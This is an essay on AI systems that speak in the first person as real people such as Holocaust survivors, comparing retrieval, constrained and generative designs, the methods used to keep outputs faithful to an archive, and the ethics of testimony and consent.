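# When an AI speaking for a real person should only retrieve and never generate

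## Three ways a machine can answer for a real person

Some computer systems answer questions in the first person as a real person, living or dead. Museums use them to let visitors question a Holocaust survivor or a former president, companies sell them as stand-ins for experts, and families commission them to preserve a relative's voice. The *represented person* is the one in whose name the system answers, and the *archive* is the fixed body of recordings or writings that this person left or approved. These systems can look alike to a visitor, but they differ in where their words come from. The difference is easiest to see by putting one question to three designs.

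In an early demonstration, Artstein, Traum and colleagues (2014) filmed a long interview with Pinchas Gutter, who survived the Majdanek camp as a boy, and cut it into clips. In the sample dialogue in *Time-Offset Interaction with a Holocaust Survivor*, Gutter has just mentioned a twin sister, whom the Nazis murdered. The demonstrator asks, "Do you remember Sabina?" The software plays a clip in which Gutter tells how she ran to their mother after the family reached the camp, and says that when he thinks of her now he can picture her long blonde braid "and nothing else". The words and the voice are his, and the software chose only which clip to play. This is a *retrieval-only system*, which can output only passages or clips already in the archive.

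A *constrained system* instead composes new sentences but must keep to passages it has retrieved. If it retrieved the transcript of that clip, it might reply that Sabina was Gutter's twin, that she was blonde, and that he sees her braid when he thinks of her. Each of those facts is in the transcript. But Gutter never spoke that sentence, and it omits the "nothing else", which is most of what he was telling the listener.

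In *free generation*, the software has no archive and works only from a character description, such as a warm, elderly survivor whose twin sister was murdered. It could easily invent games the twins played or a song she liked. The answer would be fluent and perhaps moving, but it would contradict the one thing Gutter did say on the subject, that almost nothing is left.

### What the software does

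Both composing designs use a language model. *If These Walls Could Talk* (Løvlie, 2026), a study of museum chatbots, describes such a model as a statistical machine that predicts the next word in a text. Its makers train it on enormous amounts of text until it predicts well, then train it further on people's reactions so that its replies please them. It answers a question piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of what came before.

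"Likely" here means likely given everything the model has absorbed, and that can pull an answer away from the truth. Løvlie retells a 2022 experiment in which Lin and colleagues asked several sizes of the model GPT-3 what happens if you break a mirror. A middling version answered that the mirror would shatter. The largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, because people write that so often. Models have since become far more reliable on general facts, but general facts are not much help with a single life. As Jones, in *How We Built Kara Swisher's Digital Twin*, points out, a chatbot that tells a D-Day veteran's story produces an amalgam of many accounts, some of them fictional. (Jones is technology chief at StoryFile, a company that makes interactive recordings of people.)

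Fluent output that is untrue or has no source is usually called *hallucination*. A chatbot speaking as a real person can hallucinate that person's memories. Lee (2025), a researcher on digital archives and the grandson of an Auschwitz survivor, asked an Anne Frank chatbot from the education company SchoolAI how she had felt in Auschwitz. Frank had stopped writing in her diary before she reached the camp, but the chatbot replied, "When I arrived at Auschwitz, I felt afraid and alone," and described missing her family and holding on to hope. SchoolAI had announced extra safeguards for sensitive topics some months earlier, in *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025), after a user's criticisms of the same character spread online.

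The reply is *invented testimony*, a first-person statement about events or beliefs that the represented person never made. That holds even though Frank may have felt afraid and alone, as most people would have. A better-informed model would have the same problem. It might get the camp's layout and the dates right, but it could not learn what Anne Frank had to say about Auschwitz, because that is not in the record.

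Retrieval is an older and simpler technique, essentially search. The designers of the Gutter system linked each recorded answer to sample questions. The software learned from these pairs which words in a question tend to go with which words in an answer. It scores every clip against a new question and plays the best match. If the best score falls below a set threshold, it plays a *fallback reply*, such as a clip of Gutter saying he regrets that he won't be able to answer.

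A search can also return a genuine passage that does not answer the question, a *false match*. David Traum, who helped build the system at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, described this problem in *The virtual Holocaust survivor* (2016), an article on the institute's website. He said that everything comes from Gutter, but the technology decides which recording to present, and sometimes Gutter "may seem" to address a somewhat different question. Playback ensures *verbatim fidelity*, which means that the person said or wrote every word attributed to them. It may not ensure *contextual fidelity*, which means that the words, as an answer to this question, keep the meaning they had where the person first said them.

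Retrieval-augmented generation combines the two techniques. The software searches the archive, then gives a language model the question and the best passages, with an instruction to answer from them. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes an exhibit of this type at the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library, where a life-size digital Roosevelt converses with visitors, drawing on about 300,000 digitised records. A model given the right passage is much less likely to make something up, but it can still add a detail that no passage contains.

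### Evidence, advice, portrait

How much this matters depends on what the listener thinks the words are, which varies with who is supposed to be speaking.

A *witness* reports events that they lived through, and listeners take the report as evidence. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025), an ethical analysis of AI versions of atrocity survivors, borrows a description of testimony as "both a source of evidence and an ethical and political act". It also recounts that courts and historians often preferred documents to survivors' testimony in the first years after the war, and that attitudes shifted largely with the Eichmann trial in the 1960s. An AI that makes up a survivor's words puts the credibility they gained at risk.

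People want advice from an *expert*. In August 2020 the Museum of Science in Boston let visitors ask a digital Dr Ashish Jha about COVID-19. It drew on more than 550 recorded answers, according to StoryFile, the museum's partner. Verbatim fidelity matters less here, because an answer can be word for word what an expert said in the summer of 2020 and still be poor guidance a year later. The remedy is to ask the expert again, if they are alive. Scott Stevens of Carnegie Mellon University sketched such an arrangement in the 1990s, as Kiernan (1998) reported in *Multimedia Data Base at Carnegie Mellon Lets You 'Interview' Albert Einstein*. Junior neurosurgeons would put questions to a senior colleague's recordings, any question without an answer would go to the senior surgeon in person, and the reply would be added to the database.

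The third kind is the *archived individual*, a relative or historical figure whom people question mainly to learn what he or she was like. When Marina Smith, a British Holocaust educator, died in 2022, mourners at her funeral could question her recorded image, and IFLScience reported that the answers were entirely her own words. Accurate answers can still disappoint. Lee describes Fred-bot, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his daughter Amy, a cartoonist, made from the papers of Ray's father, Fred. It answers by retrieving sentences that Fred wrote. Ray found it alienating because so many of the documents were "utilitarian" and the journals cryptic.

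One person can be all of these at different times. Lee's grandmother, Rita Schorr, testified in a German court in 1967 against an SS officer. Ten years later she mailed her daughter a series of tapes, telling a story she could not yet tell her face to face. A system built on both would deliver sworn evidence and private confidence in the same voice. Schorr also gave three possible birth years, because she could not remember and had no document to settle it. A retrieval-only system could play any one of the three and quote her accurately, but a user who took it as evidence would be certain of a year that Schorr herself was unsure of.

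### From laser discs to language models

In the first machines of this kind, people matched every question to its answer by hand. "Ask the President", which opened in 1990 at the Richard Nixon library in California, had two touch screens, more than 280 preset questions and over five hours of video on ten laser discs. Its maker described the method in the Los Angeles Times article *Nixon Library Technology Lets Visitors 'Interview' Him*: "You find a piece that sounds like an answer, and you formulate a question." This ruled out false matches but limited visitors to the questions its makers had chosen. A columnist who picked the question of whether Nixon's first campaign had been a mudslinging one was told that it was "very gentlemanly". *Presidential Library Says What Nixon Wants to Hear* compares that reply with a biographer's account of half-truths and Red-baiting. By the late 1990s, the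 Synthetic Interview let users speak their own questions to Albert Einstein, played by an actor in about 500 clips. Marinelli and Stevens presented the system in *Synthetic Interviews* as conversation with a lifelike character. Stevens told Kiernan that 90 to 95 percent of the clips re-created things Einstein had said or written. The researchers wrote the rest, including Einstein's explanation of what happened to his brain after he died. When Kiernan asked for advice to young scientists, the reply was a long talk about living alone in a lighthouse.

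In 2014, Artstein and colleagues replaced the actor with a recorded Holocaust survivor, Gutter. Their first version had 19 of his statements, three of them fallback replies. A year later, *New Dimensions in Testimony* (Traum, Jones and colleagues, 2015) reported more than 1,700. The resulting project, Dimensions in Testimony, now runs in over a dozen museums, according to *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs* (Gamber, 2025). Meanwhile, chatbot technology was moving away from retrieval. *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (Sutcliffe, 2024) traces it from hand-written patterns, through systems that retrieve a stored response, to neural networks that compose one. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, anyone could create a historical character by writing a paragraph of description. The Dalí Museum in Florida connected a lobster-shaped telephone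 to a language model with a synthetic Dalí voice. The Metropolitan Museum in New York let visitors text with an AI version of the socialite who had once worn a wedding dress on display. Builders no longer needed an archive to make a character, so for the first time, those who used only an archive were giving up the ability to generate new answers.

### The dispute over new words

Masha Pearl thinks builders should only retrieve from the archive. She runs The Blue Card, a charity for Holocaust survivors in need, which helped develop a hologram of the survivor Sonia Warshawski for classrooms. In *AI is preserving Holocaust survivor stories. But should it be trusted?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, June 2026), she wrote that the system "does not generate. It retrieves." If Warshawski never said something, the system stops, and Pearl calls that silence "the whole point". In a Newsday essay a month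 earlier, she called the design "deliberately nongenerative".

Pearl makes two arguments, and the first is stronger. It is that a generative system can put invented words in the voice of someone who survived genocide, in a field that already has to contend with ignorance and hatred. This holds whatever the survivor was like. The second is that survivors decide what to tell and what to withhold, and "that choosing is part of the testimony", so a system that fills the gaps overrides a decision. But some gaps exist only because the interviewer never raised the subject. When a reporter for The Forward asked the hologram of a survivor named Firestone about Black Lives Matter, it played a recorded apology: "unfortunately I was never asked that question." Playing nothing is honest for both kinds of gap, but it respects a witness's choice only when the witness chose to withhold something.

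People can have sincere reasons for wanting a machine to generate answers. Shwartz Altshuler, writing about her grandmother's undocumented moments, describes a temptation "not to lie, but to draw nearer". Wang and colleagues argue for generation on the grounds that it includes more people. Replaying recorded people, they write, "eliminates fabrication but fixes the answer set", so it can't answer open-ended or present-day questions. It also works only for people who were interviewed at length while they were alive, which excludes Roosevelt and nearly everyone else who has ever lived. Their exhibit therefore composes its answers. When a visitor asks about something after Roosevelt's time, it looks for a documented parallel in his life and bases its answer on that.

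This reply has a gap, because a man who was never filmed may still have left letters that a machine can quote, as Fred-bot does. The lack of film does not by itself force anyone to compose new sentences. Wang and colleagues' real aim is a conversation for visitors who would never search an archive but will question a figure standing in the room, and quotation serves those visitors badly. They call this a wager and leave open whether it will succeed.

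It is also unclear whether the constrained design can be both reliable and lifelike. The National Gallery of Denmark used retrieval-augmented generation to build a chatbot of the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen, and was confident that it would say nothing untrue. According to Løvlie, the chatbot could not handle most of what visitors might ask, including what the artist had loved or hated. The museum printed cards with questions it could answer, which gave visitors roughly what Nixon's touch screen had offered. Løvlie concludes that efforts to make these systems reliable may ruin the lifelike talk that made them attractive. One exhibit is weak evidence of a general dilemma, since a larger archive or a better model might have handled more of the same questions.

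StoryFile uses both retrieval and generation. For historical figures, according to its page *Digital Recreations*, the software plays a recorded answer if there is one and otherwise generates speech from sources that curators have approved. For the journalist Kara Swisher, the company recorded 77 responses and used a generative model to produce other answers from her articles, podcasts and memoir. Swisher tried the result and complained that it was too compliant. But when someone asks a survivor about a concentration camp, Jones writes, the answer "should come from something they actually said".

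## What each design can and cannot guarantee

A rule that an answer must come from something the person said could require the person's exact words, or it could also allow a paraphrase or a claim that follows from what they said. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines these possibilities precisely. The paper is about search engines and chatbots that cite web pages, but its definitions also apply to an AI that speaks for a person.

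An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a museum has four recorded answers from a retired harbour pilot.

| What the interviewer asked | What the pilot answered |
|---|---|
| What do you remember of the collision? | "I heard her engines before I saw her. I was frightened, more for the deckhand than for myself. He was nineteen." |
| Did you think of quitting? | "No, never." |
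| Is the river dangerous? | "I was never afraid of the river. I was afraid of the other ships." |
| How did you start? | "My father took me on at twelve. I've never worked anywhere but the boats." |

A visitor now asks something the interviewer did not: "Were you afraid on the night of the collision?"

### Five kinds of answer

Worledge and colleagues divide a response into units, usually sentences. Each unit *u* cites a set *Q* of quotes from the sources, and the five kinds of answer differ in how *Q* relates to *u*. In the table below, Q ⇒ u means that the quotes imply the unit, so the unit adds nothing to them. Q ⇔ u means that the unit also implies the quotes, so it leaves nothing out.

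| Kind | Relation | Answer to the visitor | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | u is itself a single quote | The collision clip, played whole | Retrieval-only |
| Quoted | Q ⇔ u, and every quote stands word for word inside u | On the night of the collision I was "frightened, more for the deckhand than for myself." | Constrained, at the strict end |
| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ u | Yes, I was scared, though more for the deckhand than for my own safety. | Constrained |
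| Entailed | Q ⇒ u | Yes, I was frightened. | Constrained |
| Abstractive | Q implies only those claims in u that carry a citation | Yes, I was frightened. I kept thinking of my wife at home. | Free generation, or a constrained system that has failed |

Free generation is the extreme case of abstractive answering, in which no claim has a source. A constrained system usually aims for entailed answers, but an added detail, such as the wife, makes an answer abstractive.

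Quoted answers are awkward in the first person. The definition requires a clear boundary between the quotes and the words that join them, which quotation marks provide in print. If a synthetic copy of the pilot's voice speaks the whole sentence, visitors can't hear which words are his. A narrator with a different voice could speak the joining words, but the result would be less like talking to the pilot.

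An entailed answer can omit almost anything in the source, because entailment only requires that the source imply the answer. "Yes, I was frightened" follows from what the pilot said, but it leaves out the nineteen-year-old he was frightened for. A strict paraphrase would have to include the nineteen-year-old, because it must also imply what the pilot said.

In exchange, an entailed answer can address questions that no single clip answers. Suppose the visitor asks whether the pilot was already on the boats at the deckhand's age. The deckhand was nineteen, and the pilot started at twelve and never worked anywhere else, so the answer is yes. A retrieval-only system could at best play the two clips containing these facts and leave the visitor to work it out.

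Worledge and colleagues measured how much people value this. They built a system for each of the five kinds. GPT-4 wrote the answers for all but the extractive one, which only listed snippets from the sources. For comparison, they added GPT-4 with citations attached after it had answered, and Google's Gemini as it stood in August and September 2024. Thirty-one paid annotators judged the answers to 480 questions, which included ordinary web searches, requests for an explanation fit for a third-grader, questions that needed facts from several sources, and requests for medical advice.

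Perceived utility rose by as much as 200 percent from the extractive end to the abstractive end, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50 percent, and people took up to three times as long to check a sentence. Just paraphrasing quotes added over 40 percent to the checking time. Gemini properly cited only 15 percent of its sentences.

The scores for particular models are now out of date. The extra effort of checking is more likely to have persisted, partly because someone must still compare a reworded sentence with its source, even when the model is better. The 200 percent figure is a poor guide to what a museum would lose by playing clips, because the extractive system in this study returned lists of web snippets averaging 236 words, and a man answering a question on film is a much better reply. Perceived utility also measures how helpful an answer looked to annotators,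 who often could not tell whether it was correct.

The study found that, on questions that needed several facts, about half of the low-rated quoted answers included the premises but not the conclusion. Recorded clips would share this weakness.

### "No, never"

Suppose the software answers the visitor's question about fear with the wrong clip, in which the pilot says, "No, never." Verbatim fidelity is perfect because the words and voice are his, but the visitor now believes the pilot was unafraid on a night when, by his own account, he was frightened.

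The clip misleads because a short answer gets most of its meaning from the question. After "Did you think of quitting?", "No, never" means that he never thought of quitting, but after the visitor's question it means that he was not afraid. The clip therefore loses contextual fidelity even though his words are unchanged.

In their formal definitions, Worledge and colleagues specify that a reader should interpret any claim in a quote in its original context. In that context, "No, never" is not about fear, and it does not imply what the visitor has just heard. The extractive relation still holds, because it requires only that the output match the quote word for word. This makes it the strictest of the five relations about wording, but it does not require the words to keep their meaning when the question changes.

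In the study's own failure analysis, only 3 of 1,383 sampled citations in quoted answers failed to support the text they accompanied, all because the quote was out of context. One answer stated a point of Indian property law that the source had listed only as an option in a multiple-choice question.

Three false matches in 1,383 is a very low rate, but the rate could be higher in an interview archive. Written web prose tends to name its subject in every sentence, while people in conversation say "no, never", "that was later" and "she did", each of which fits dozens of questions. Only tests on recorded interviews can measure the rate there.

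Two easy precautions would help. The interviewer can ask for full sentences, so that the pilot says, "No, I never thought of quitting," or the exhibit can display the original question beside each clip. The software would still sometimes choose the wrong clip, but the visitor would notice and could ask again.

### Holding the software to the archive

Builders have about six ways to restrict a system to its archive. Four guarantee by construction that any text presented as a quotation is in the archive: returning a clip's identifier, selecting a span, matching strings after generation, and limiting what the model can generate. The other two, an entailment check and a prompt instruction, only make errors rarer, and none of the six guarantees that a quotation is faithful to its original context.

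**Returning an identifier.** The builder numbers the four clips. The model compares the visitor's question with each clip and outputs a number, and ordinary code plays the file with that number. If the model outputs 7, nothing plays, because there is no clip 7. However unreliable the model is, it cannot change the pilot's words.

Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, proposes the same arrangement for medical records, with looked-up text on a blue background and the model's own words outside it. In a blog post about Yeung's method, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that the only way to guarantee that a language model has not changed a text is "don't send it through the LLM in the first place." Both warn that the model may still choose a misleading passage.

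Commercial tools now offer this for documents. With Anthropic's *Citations* feature, software splits a document into sentences, the model outputs the locations of the passages it cites, and the software fills in their text. Anthropic guarantees that the locations are valid, but not that every value a developer asks the model to extract will come with a citation. The sentences between citations are ordinary generated text, so a builder who wanted a retrieval-only pilot would have to show visitors only the cited passages.

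**Selecting a span.** The software picks out part of a passage instead of playing all of it. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions from research papers. The model labels each token (a word or piece of a word) in a retrieved passage as relevant or not, and a program copies out the relevant stretches. The output can contain only source text, which is why they call the system "hallucination-free".

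The system makes many errors. About 65 percent of the words it selected were ones that human annotators had also marked, and it found about 45 percent of the words they had marked. Its F1 score, a standard measure that combines these two figures, was 53.6 out of 100, the best of any system in the test.

Passages that hold no answer caused particular trouble. Annotators found nothing relevant in 53 of the 100 test passages, but one general-purpose language model returned nothing for only 35, so by the annotators' standard it produced at least 18 false matches. The test had just 20 questions, and Recski and colleagues admit that the right answer was often debatable.

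Span selection can also change a speaker's meaning by removing context, a danger that whole clips avoid. Software could cut "I was never afraid of the river" to "I was never afraid" and offer it to the visitor as the pilot's answer. The next sentence in the clip, about the other ships, would have corrected the impression.

**Matching strings after generation.** The model writes a reply containing quotations, and a program searches the archive for each one. The program deletes any quotation it can't find, or sends the reply back for another attempt. The check is exact and takes little compute, but it covers only the words inside the quotation marks. Its result also depends on what counts as a match.

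*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen language models on questions about clinical guidelines, and accepted quotes with small formatting differences or an ellipsis in the middle. That allowance is reasonable for guidelines, and few quotes needed it. It would be reckless for testimony, because a program that allowed any ellipsis would accept "I was never afraid … of the other ships" as the pilot's words when he said the opposite.

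**Restricting the decoder.** Before a language model adds each token to its reply, a program can look up which tokens follow the current sequence anywhere in the archive and rule out the rest. In the pilot's archive, "I was" is followed only by "frightened", "never" or "afraid", so the model cannot write "I was terrified", even if it assigns that phrase a high probability. After "I was never", the only option is "afraid".

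*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) applied this restriction only inside quotations. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022) introduced a version that scales to large collections. It uses the FM-index, a compressed index that lets a program quickly find any sequence of words and what follows it. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) and *LegalSearchLM* (2025), a system for finding court cases, use the same index.

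Many developers already constrain models with a formal grammar, for instance to force valid code. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out that a grammar fixed in advance cannot require the output to reproduce the input. This limit matters when the source text changes with every request, but much less for a single person's archive, because the builder has the whole text beforehand and can list every permitted sequence.

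The harder problem is deciding where a quotation may begin and end. "I was never afraid" is a sequence in the archive, so the decoder can produce it and stop there. The builder could require every quotation to be a whole clip, but then the decoder is only choosing a clip, which it could do more simply by outputting the clip's identifier.

**Checking entailment.** A second model checks whether the archive passages imply the proposed reply. If the check fails, the system discards the reply. This is the only one of the six methods that tests meaning directly, and it is the natural safeguard for a system that paraphrases.

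Such checkers are now roughly as good as people. Zhang and colleagues compared a checking model with two human annotators on 70 cases, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, while the annotators scored 0.85 with each other. Both annotators co-wrote the study, so they had probably agreed on a standard. A second checking model scored only 0.65 with the first. A check like this will pass some bad replies and reject some good ones.

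The result also depends on what the checker receives. If it gets the transcript "No, never", the visitor's question, and the proposed reply "I wasn't afraid," nothing in that input reveals the mistake. The builder has to store the interviewer's question with each clip and pass it to the checker. And because the check runs in one direction, it will approve "Yes, I was frightened," even though that reply leaves out the deckhand.

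The weakest method relies on the model to obey an instruction to stick to the record. Zhang and colleagues say of their own prompt that an instruction does not guarantee compliance. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues, 2025) describes a "prompt-based" double of a living person. The software gives GPT-4o the person's profile and stored memories, and GPT-4o writes in that person's style.

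### How well instructions work in 2026

Instructions have become quite effective at producing accurate quotes. Zhang and colleagues told each model to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Depending on the model, between 66 and 100 percent of the quotations passed a string match, and eleven of the fourteen models reached at least 94 percent. All 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5 passed.

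A perfect test record doesn't guarantee that a model will quote exactly on the next question. But asking the best models for exact quotation now works almost as well in practice as enforcing it, at least when the prompt is explicit.

Models quote less exactly when the prompt is vaguer. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (Chen and Ou, 2026) tested four commercial models on invented interviews between parents and teachers. The prompt asked for each concern to draw on the parent's own words, but did not say that the quotation had to be exact. DeepSeek-V3.2 copied word for word 95 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash only 41 percent. These figures are rough, since the test used ten interviews and at most 40 quotations per model. Oral histories are also conversations, so a model that tidies a parent's phrasing would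 presumably tidy a survivor's too.

An accurate quote may also fail to support the claim it is attached to. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37 percent of them. The best model on this measure, GPT-5 mini, reached 78 percent. When the support was incomplete, the claim usually included one detail that was not in the quote. For example, one model correctly quoted a recommendation of low-dose aspirin in pregnancy but added that treatment should start at twelve weeks.

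Most of the unsupported claims, though, came from Claude Opus 5 quoting too little of what it had read, not from invention. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search all of that material for the missing support, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85 percent. The remaining 15 percent is more worrying for someone building a constrained system, and the figure may be higher in a museum. A language model generated all 222 test questions from passages in the guidelines so that the guidelines would contain an answer, but museum visitors will also ask questions that the sources don't answer.

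Free generation has no archive to match against, so no comparable measurement exists. The nearest equivalent is asking a model to cite sources from memory. *GhostCite* (2026) examined 331,809 model-generated citations and found that just over half were invalid. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that between 10 and 98 percent of responses contained a fabricated reference, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35 percent.

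A bibliographic reference is a strict test because it consists almost entirely of names and numbers. But it resembles the most important request made of an AI speaking for a real person, which is to show where the person said something. Models do that well when given the text but badly from memory.

### When the archive is itself generated

All these methods tie the output to the stored text, so they provide no protection if a model wrote that text.

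*Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola, 2025) describes a Vincent van Gogh character that answers from 1,774 first-person memories. Van Gogh wrote none of them in that form; 913 came from a biography and 861 from letters. The letters include some that other people wrote to him, so some of "his" memories may be based on someone else's words.

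A language model, prompted to act as a screenwriter, turned each passage into a short scene with a voiceover by Van Gogh. A second model, prompted to act as an expert biographer, added a date, a place, emotions and a summary. When a visitor asks a question, the software searches the summaries, retrieves up to three memories, and has a language model compose a reply from them.

The screenwriting step can invent testimony. In one example, the original passage reports that Van Gogh was isolated in Arles in the summer of 1888 and that his brother Theo urged him to paint less quickly. In the voiceover, Van Gogh mentions Theo's plea and then asks, "But how can I deny the fervor that fuels my existence?" The passage doesn't say how Van Gogh took the advice. The model made up his response, which is now in the database under his name.

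If a museum built a retrieval-only system on this database, visitors would hear the sentence about fervor, which Van Gogh never said, even though every safeguard worked as designed. The system would return the identifier of a real entry and reproduce the entry exactly. A string match would find the sentence, and an entailment check would confirm that the stored text supports it.

Common quality scores have the same limitation, since they don't test whether the retrieved text is itself accurate. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola measured "faithfulness", the share of claims in a reply that the retrieved text supports. With GPT-4, their system, which worked from rewritten memories, scored 0.73, while a conventional system that retrieved passages straight from the biography and the letters scored 0.58. They acknowledge that the score doesn't measure the accuracy of the retrieved text.

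The researchers checked some of the memories by hand and corrected 14 that the model had dated outside Van Gogh's lifetime. Those 14 are under one percent of the total, but that count covers only impossible dates. A memory dated to the wrong month of 1888 would have passed, as would a correctly dated memory containing an invented feeling.

The only remedy is to compare the stored text with its sources before the system opens, and to keep a link from each entry to its source document. A living person could also review generated answers. If a model drafted new answers from a newspaper report of the collision, the pilot could read them, strike out what was wrong and approve the rest. He still would not have spoken the approved sentences, but he would have adopted them, much as a witness signs a statement that a lawyer has drafted.

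## Arguments for and against giving a real person new words

If the pilot dies before approving the drafted answers, the answers may still be true, but nobody has vouched for them. How much that matters is one of the main disagreements between people who would only retrieve existing words and people who would let a machine compose new ones.

### Nobody vouches for a generated sentence

The philosopher Richard Moran gives a reason to think it matters a great deal. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he argues that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and so gives you a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view of testimony. Peter Graham gives an example in his review of Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If you watch a friend get up for another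 beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If the friend tells you there is beer, you also have a right to complain when you find none.

Moran was writing about ordinary conversation, but his view supports an argument about machines that speak for the dead:

1. Testimony gives listeners a special reason for belief because a speaker has taken responsibility for its truth.
2. No speaker has taken responsibility for a sentence that a model composes in a dead witness's name.
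3. The sentence therefore cannot give listeners that reason, however much it sounds like testimony.

Graham doubts the first premise. He agrees that people sometimes give such assurances, but notes that small children tell us where their toys are without taking on that responsibility. He thinks much telling fits an older account by Paul Grice, in which a speaker intends the listener to form a belief, partly by recognising that intention.

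This criticism doesn't refute the second premise, and Grice's account also requires a speaker. A witness who died in 2019 had no intentions about a sentence that software composed in 2026. But builders can use Graham's account to reply that if testimony is just one kind of evidence, a reliable enough model might supply equally good evidence. Moran compares evidence that someone produced on purpose to a planted footprint, which we distrust once we know who put it there. Graham answers that whether we should distrust such evidence depends on why the person produced it, and a museum could truthfully say that it built its model to inform people.

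The museum would still have to show that the model is reliable about this one person. It could hide some of her recorded answers from the model and test whether the model predicts them. If the predictions were good, a curator could justifiably say, "She would probably have told you she was afraid," but "I was afraid" would still not be her statement. The test would also show little about subjects she avoided, where her answers might have been quite different from the ones she recorded.

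In playback, the visitor only overhears what the survivor told an interviewer. Philosophers disagree about whether overhearers get the special reason to believe a speaker that an assurance gives the person addressed. According to Graham's review, Moran thinks they do. Anyone in earshot can rely on a speaker who is answerable to someone, just as every driver has reason to expect that others will mostly keep to a speed limit, even though only the police can enforce it. Benjamin McMyler and Edward Hinchman hold that only the person addressed gets the special reason. Even on their view, a survivor who spends a week answering questions for future museum visitors is arguably addressing those visitors.

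A speaker vouches for a claim, though, and the same words can make different claims. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a reply to Moran in a student journal, cites a Louisiana case in which a suspect asked the police for "a lawyer dog". He was calling the officer "dog", but a judge found the request ambiguous. The reply concludes that listeners need evidence about the speaker and the setting to interpret what they are told. Our pilot vouched that he had never thought of quitting. When the software plays "No, never" in answer to a question about fear, it conveys a claim he did not vouch for, so the assurance argument counts against that clip as much as against a generated sentence.

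### A witness's words and silences

Pearl argues that a survivor's testimony includes the survivor's decisions about what to say and how to say it. On this view, a generative system's output is not the survivor's testimony, because the system makes those decisions instead.

Scholars of testimony support the first premise. Papier (2023), in *An Interactive Biography of the Survivor or a Survivor's Hologram?*, quotes the psychoanalyst Dori Laub, who held that the experience "of giving testimony" matters in witnessing, not just the information. On the second premise, Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, compare a chatbot with a book. Readers of a book interpret the words its author chose, whereas a chatbot does part of the interpreting before the reader sees anything.

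Leaving out a few words can change what a person meant. Eva Kor, who survived Josef Mengele's experiments at Auschwitz as a child, returned there in 1995 and read out a declaration: "In my own name, I forgive all Nazis." A model could easily shorten this to "I forgive the Nazis." That drops the phrase that made clear she was speaking only for herself, and other survivors still object to her position. Kozlovski and Makhortykh also warn that a model's tendency to give the most common answer can erase an unusual view like Kor's. They worry about the opposite error too, because a duplicate that talked only of forgiveness would make her a caricature.

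The best reply is that witnesses change their own words to suit the audience. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that AI could tone down graphic detail for young children, and a survivor visiting a primary school would presumably do the same. But in that case the survivor decides what to leave out. A museum can get the same result by recording a version for children while the witness is alive.

The argument is weaker for silences, since people don't always choose what they leave unsaid, but some silences are recorded on film. Papier quotes a visitor who noticed that the recorded Pinchas Gutter sometimes pauses for 15 to 20 seconds to collect his thoughts. A generated Gutter could pause too, but a visitor would learn nothing about the real man from it.

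### Consent to sentences nobody can foresee

A witness might simply agree to all this in advance. The objection is that such an agreement would not be worth much:

1. To give informed consent, people must know roughly what they are agreeing to.
2. Nobody can foresee what a generative system will say in their name.
3. So nobody can give informed consent in advance to everything it will say.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh say it is unclear whether anyone can meaningfully consent to an AI giving unpredictable answers on their behalf. They add that elderly survivors may struggle to understand the technology, and may be so eager to share their stories that they don't fully consider the risks.

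But people often agree to things they can't foresee. A politician lets a press secretary answer questions, and an elderly man gives his daughter power of attorney. Both consent to a person and a procedure rather than to specific outcomes, and a survivor could arguably do the same with a machine.

Delegating the announcement of a position differs from delegating testimony about the past. If a senator authorises her press secretary to announce her position on a bill, the announcement can make it her position, but nothing a survivor signs can make it true that she saw a particular guard. The senator also keeps control, because she can correct her secretary the next morning. No one can correct a chatbot after she dies, and a power of attorney normally ends at death, which is when a memorial chatbot starts to matter most.

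The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed to a replica of himself, a language model that Strasser and colleagues trained on his writings. Their agreement stated that no third party would get access and that the replica would not outlive him. Karpus and Strasser report that the team deleted it after he died. Dennett could not have predicted the replica's sentences, but the terms gave him control over who would read them and for how long. A museum could hardly offer a survivor those terms, since its exhibit is meant to reach the public after the survivor's death.

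Karpus and Strasser also argue that if a replica counts as an extension of a person, someone who consented to it should accept responsibility for the effects of what it produces. That would provide some of the vouching that Moran's view requires. But it would also mean that a survivor who consented took responsibility for false memories before the replica produced them.

Retrieval has a milder version of the consent problem. A witness can watch every clip and remove some, but she can't review every question the software might match to a clip. The risk is smaller than with generated speech because she has said everything the system can play.

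### What archives promised, and what deniers could use

USC Shoah Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), on Dimensions in Testimony, states, "We do not alter, edit or manipulate answers that survivors give." A later version adds "censor" to the list, and the foundation calls the policy a promise to the interviewees and their families. One argument against generating new sentences for the survivors is that it would break this promise.

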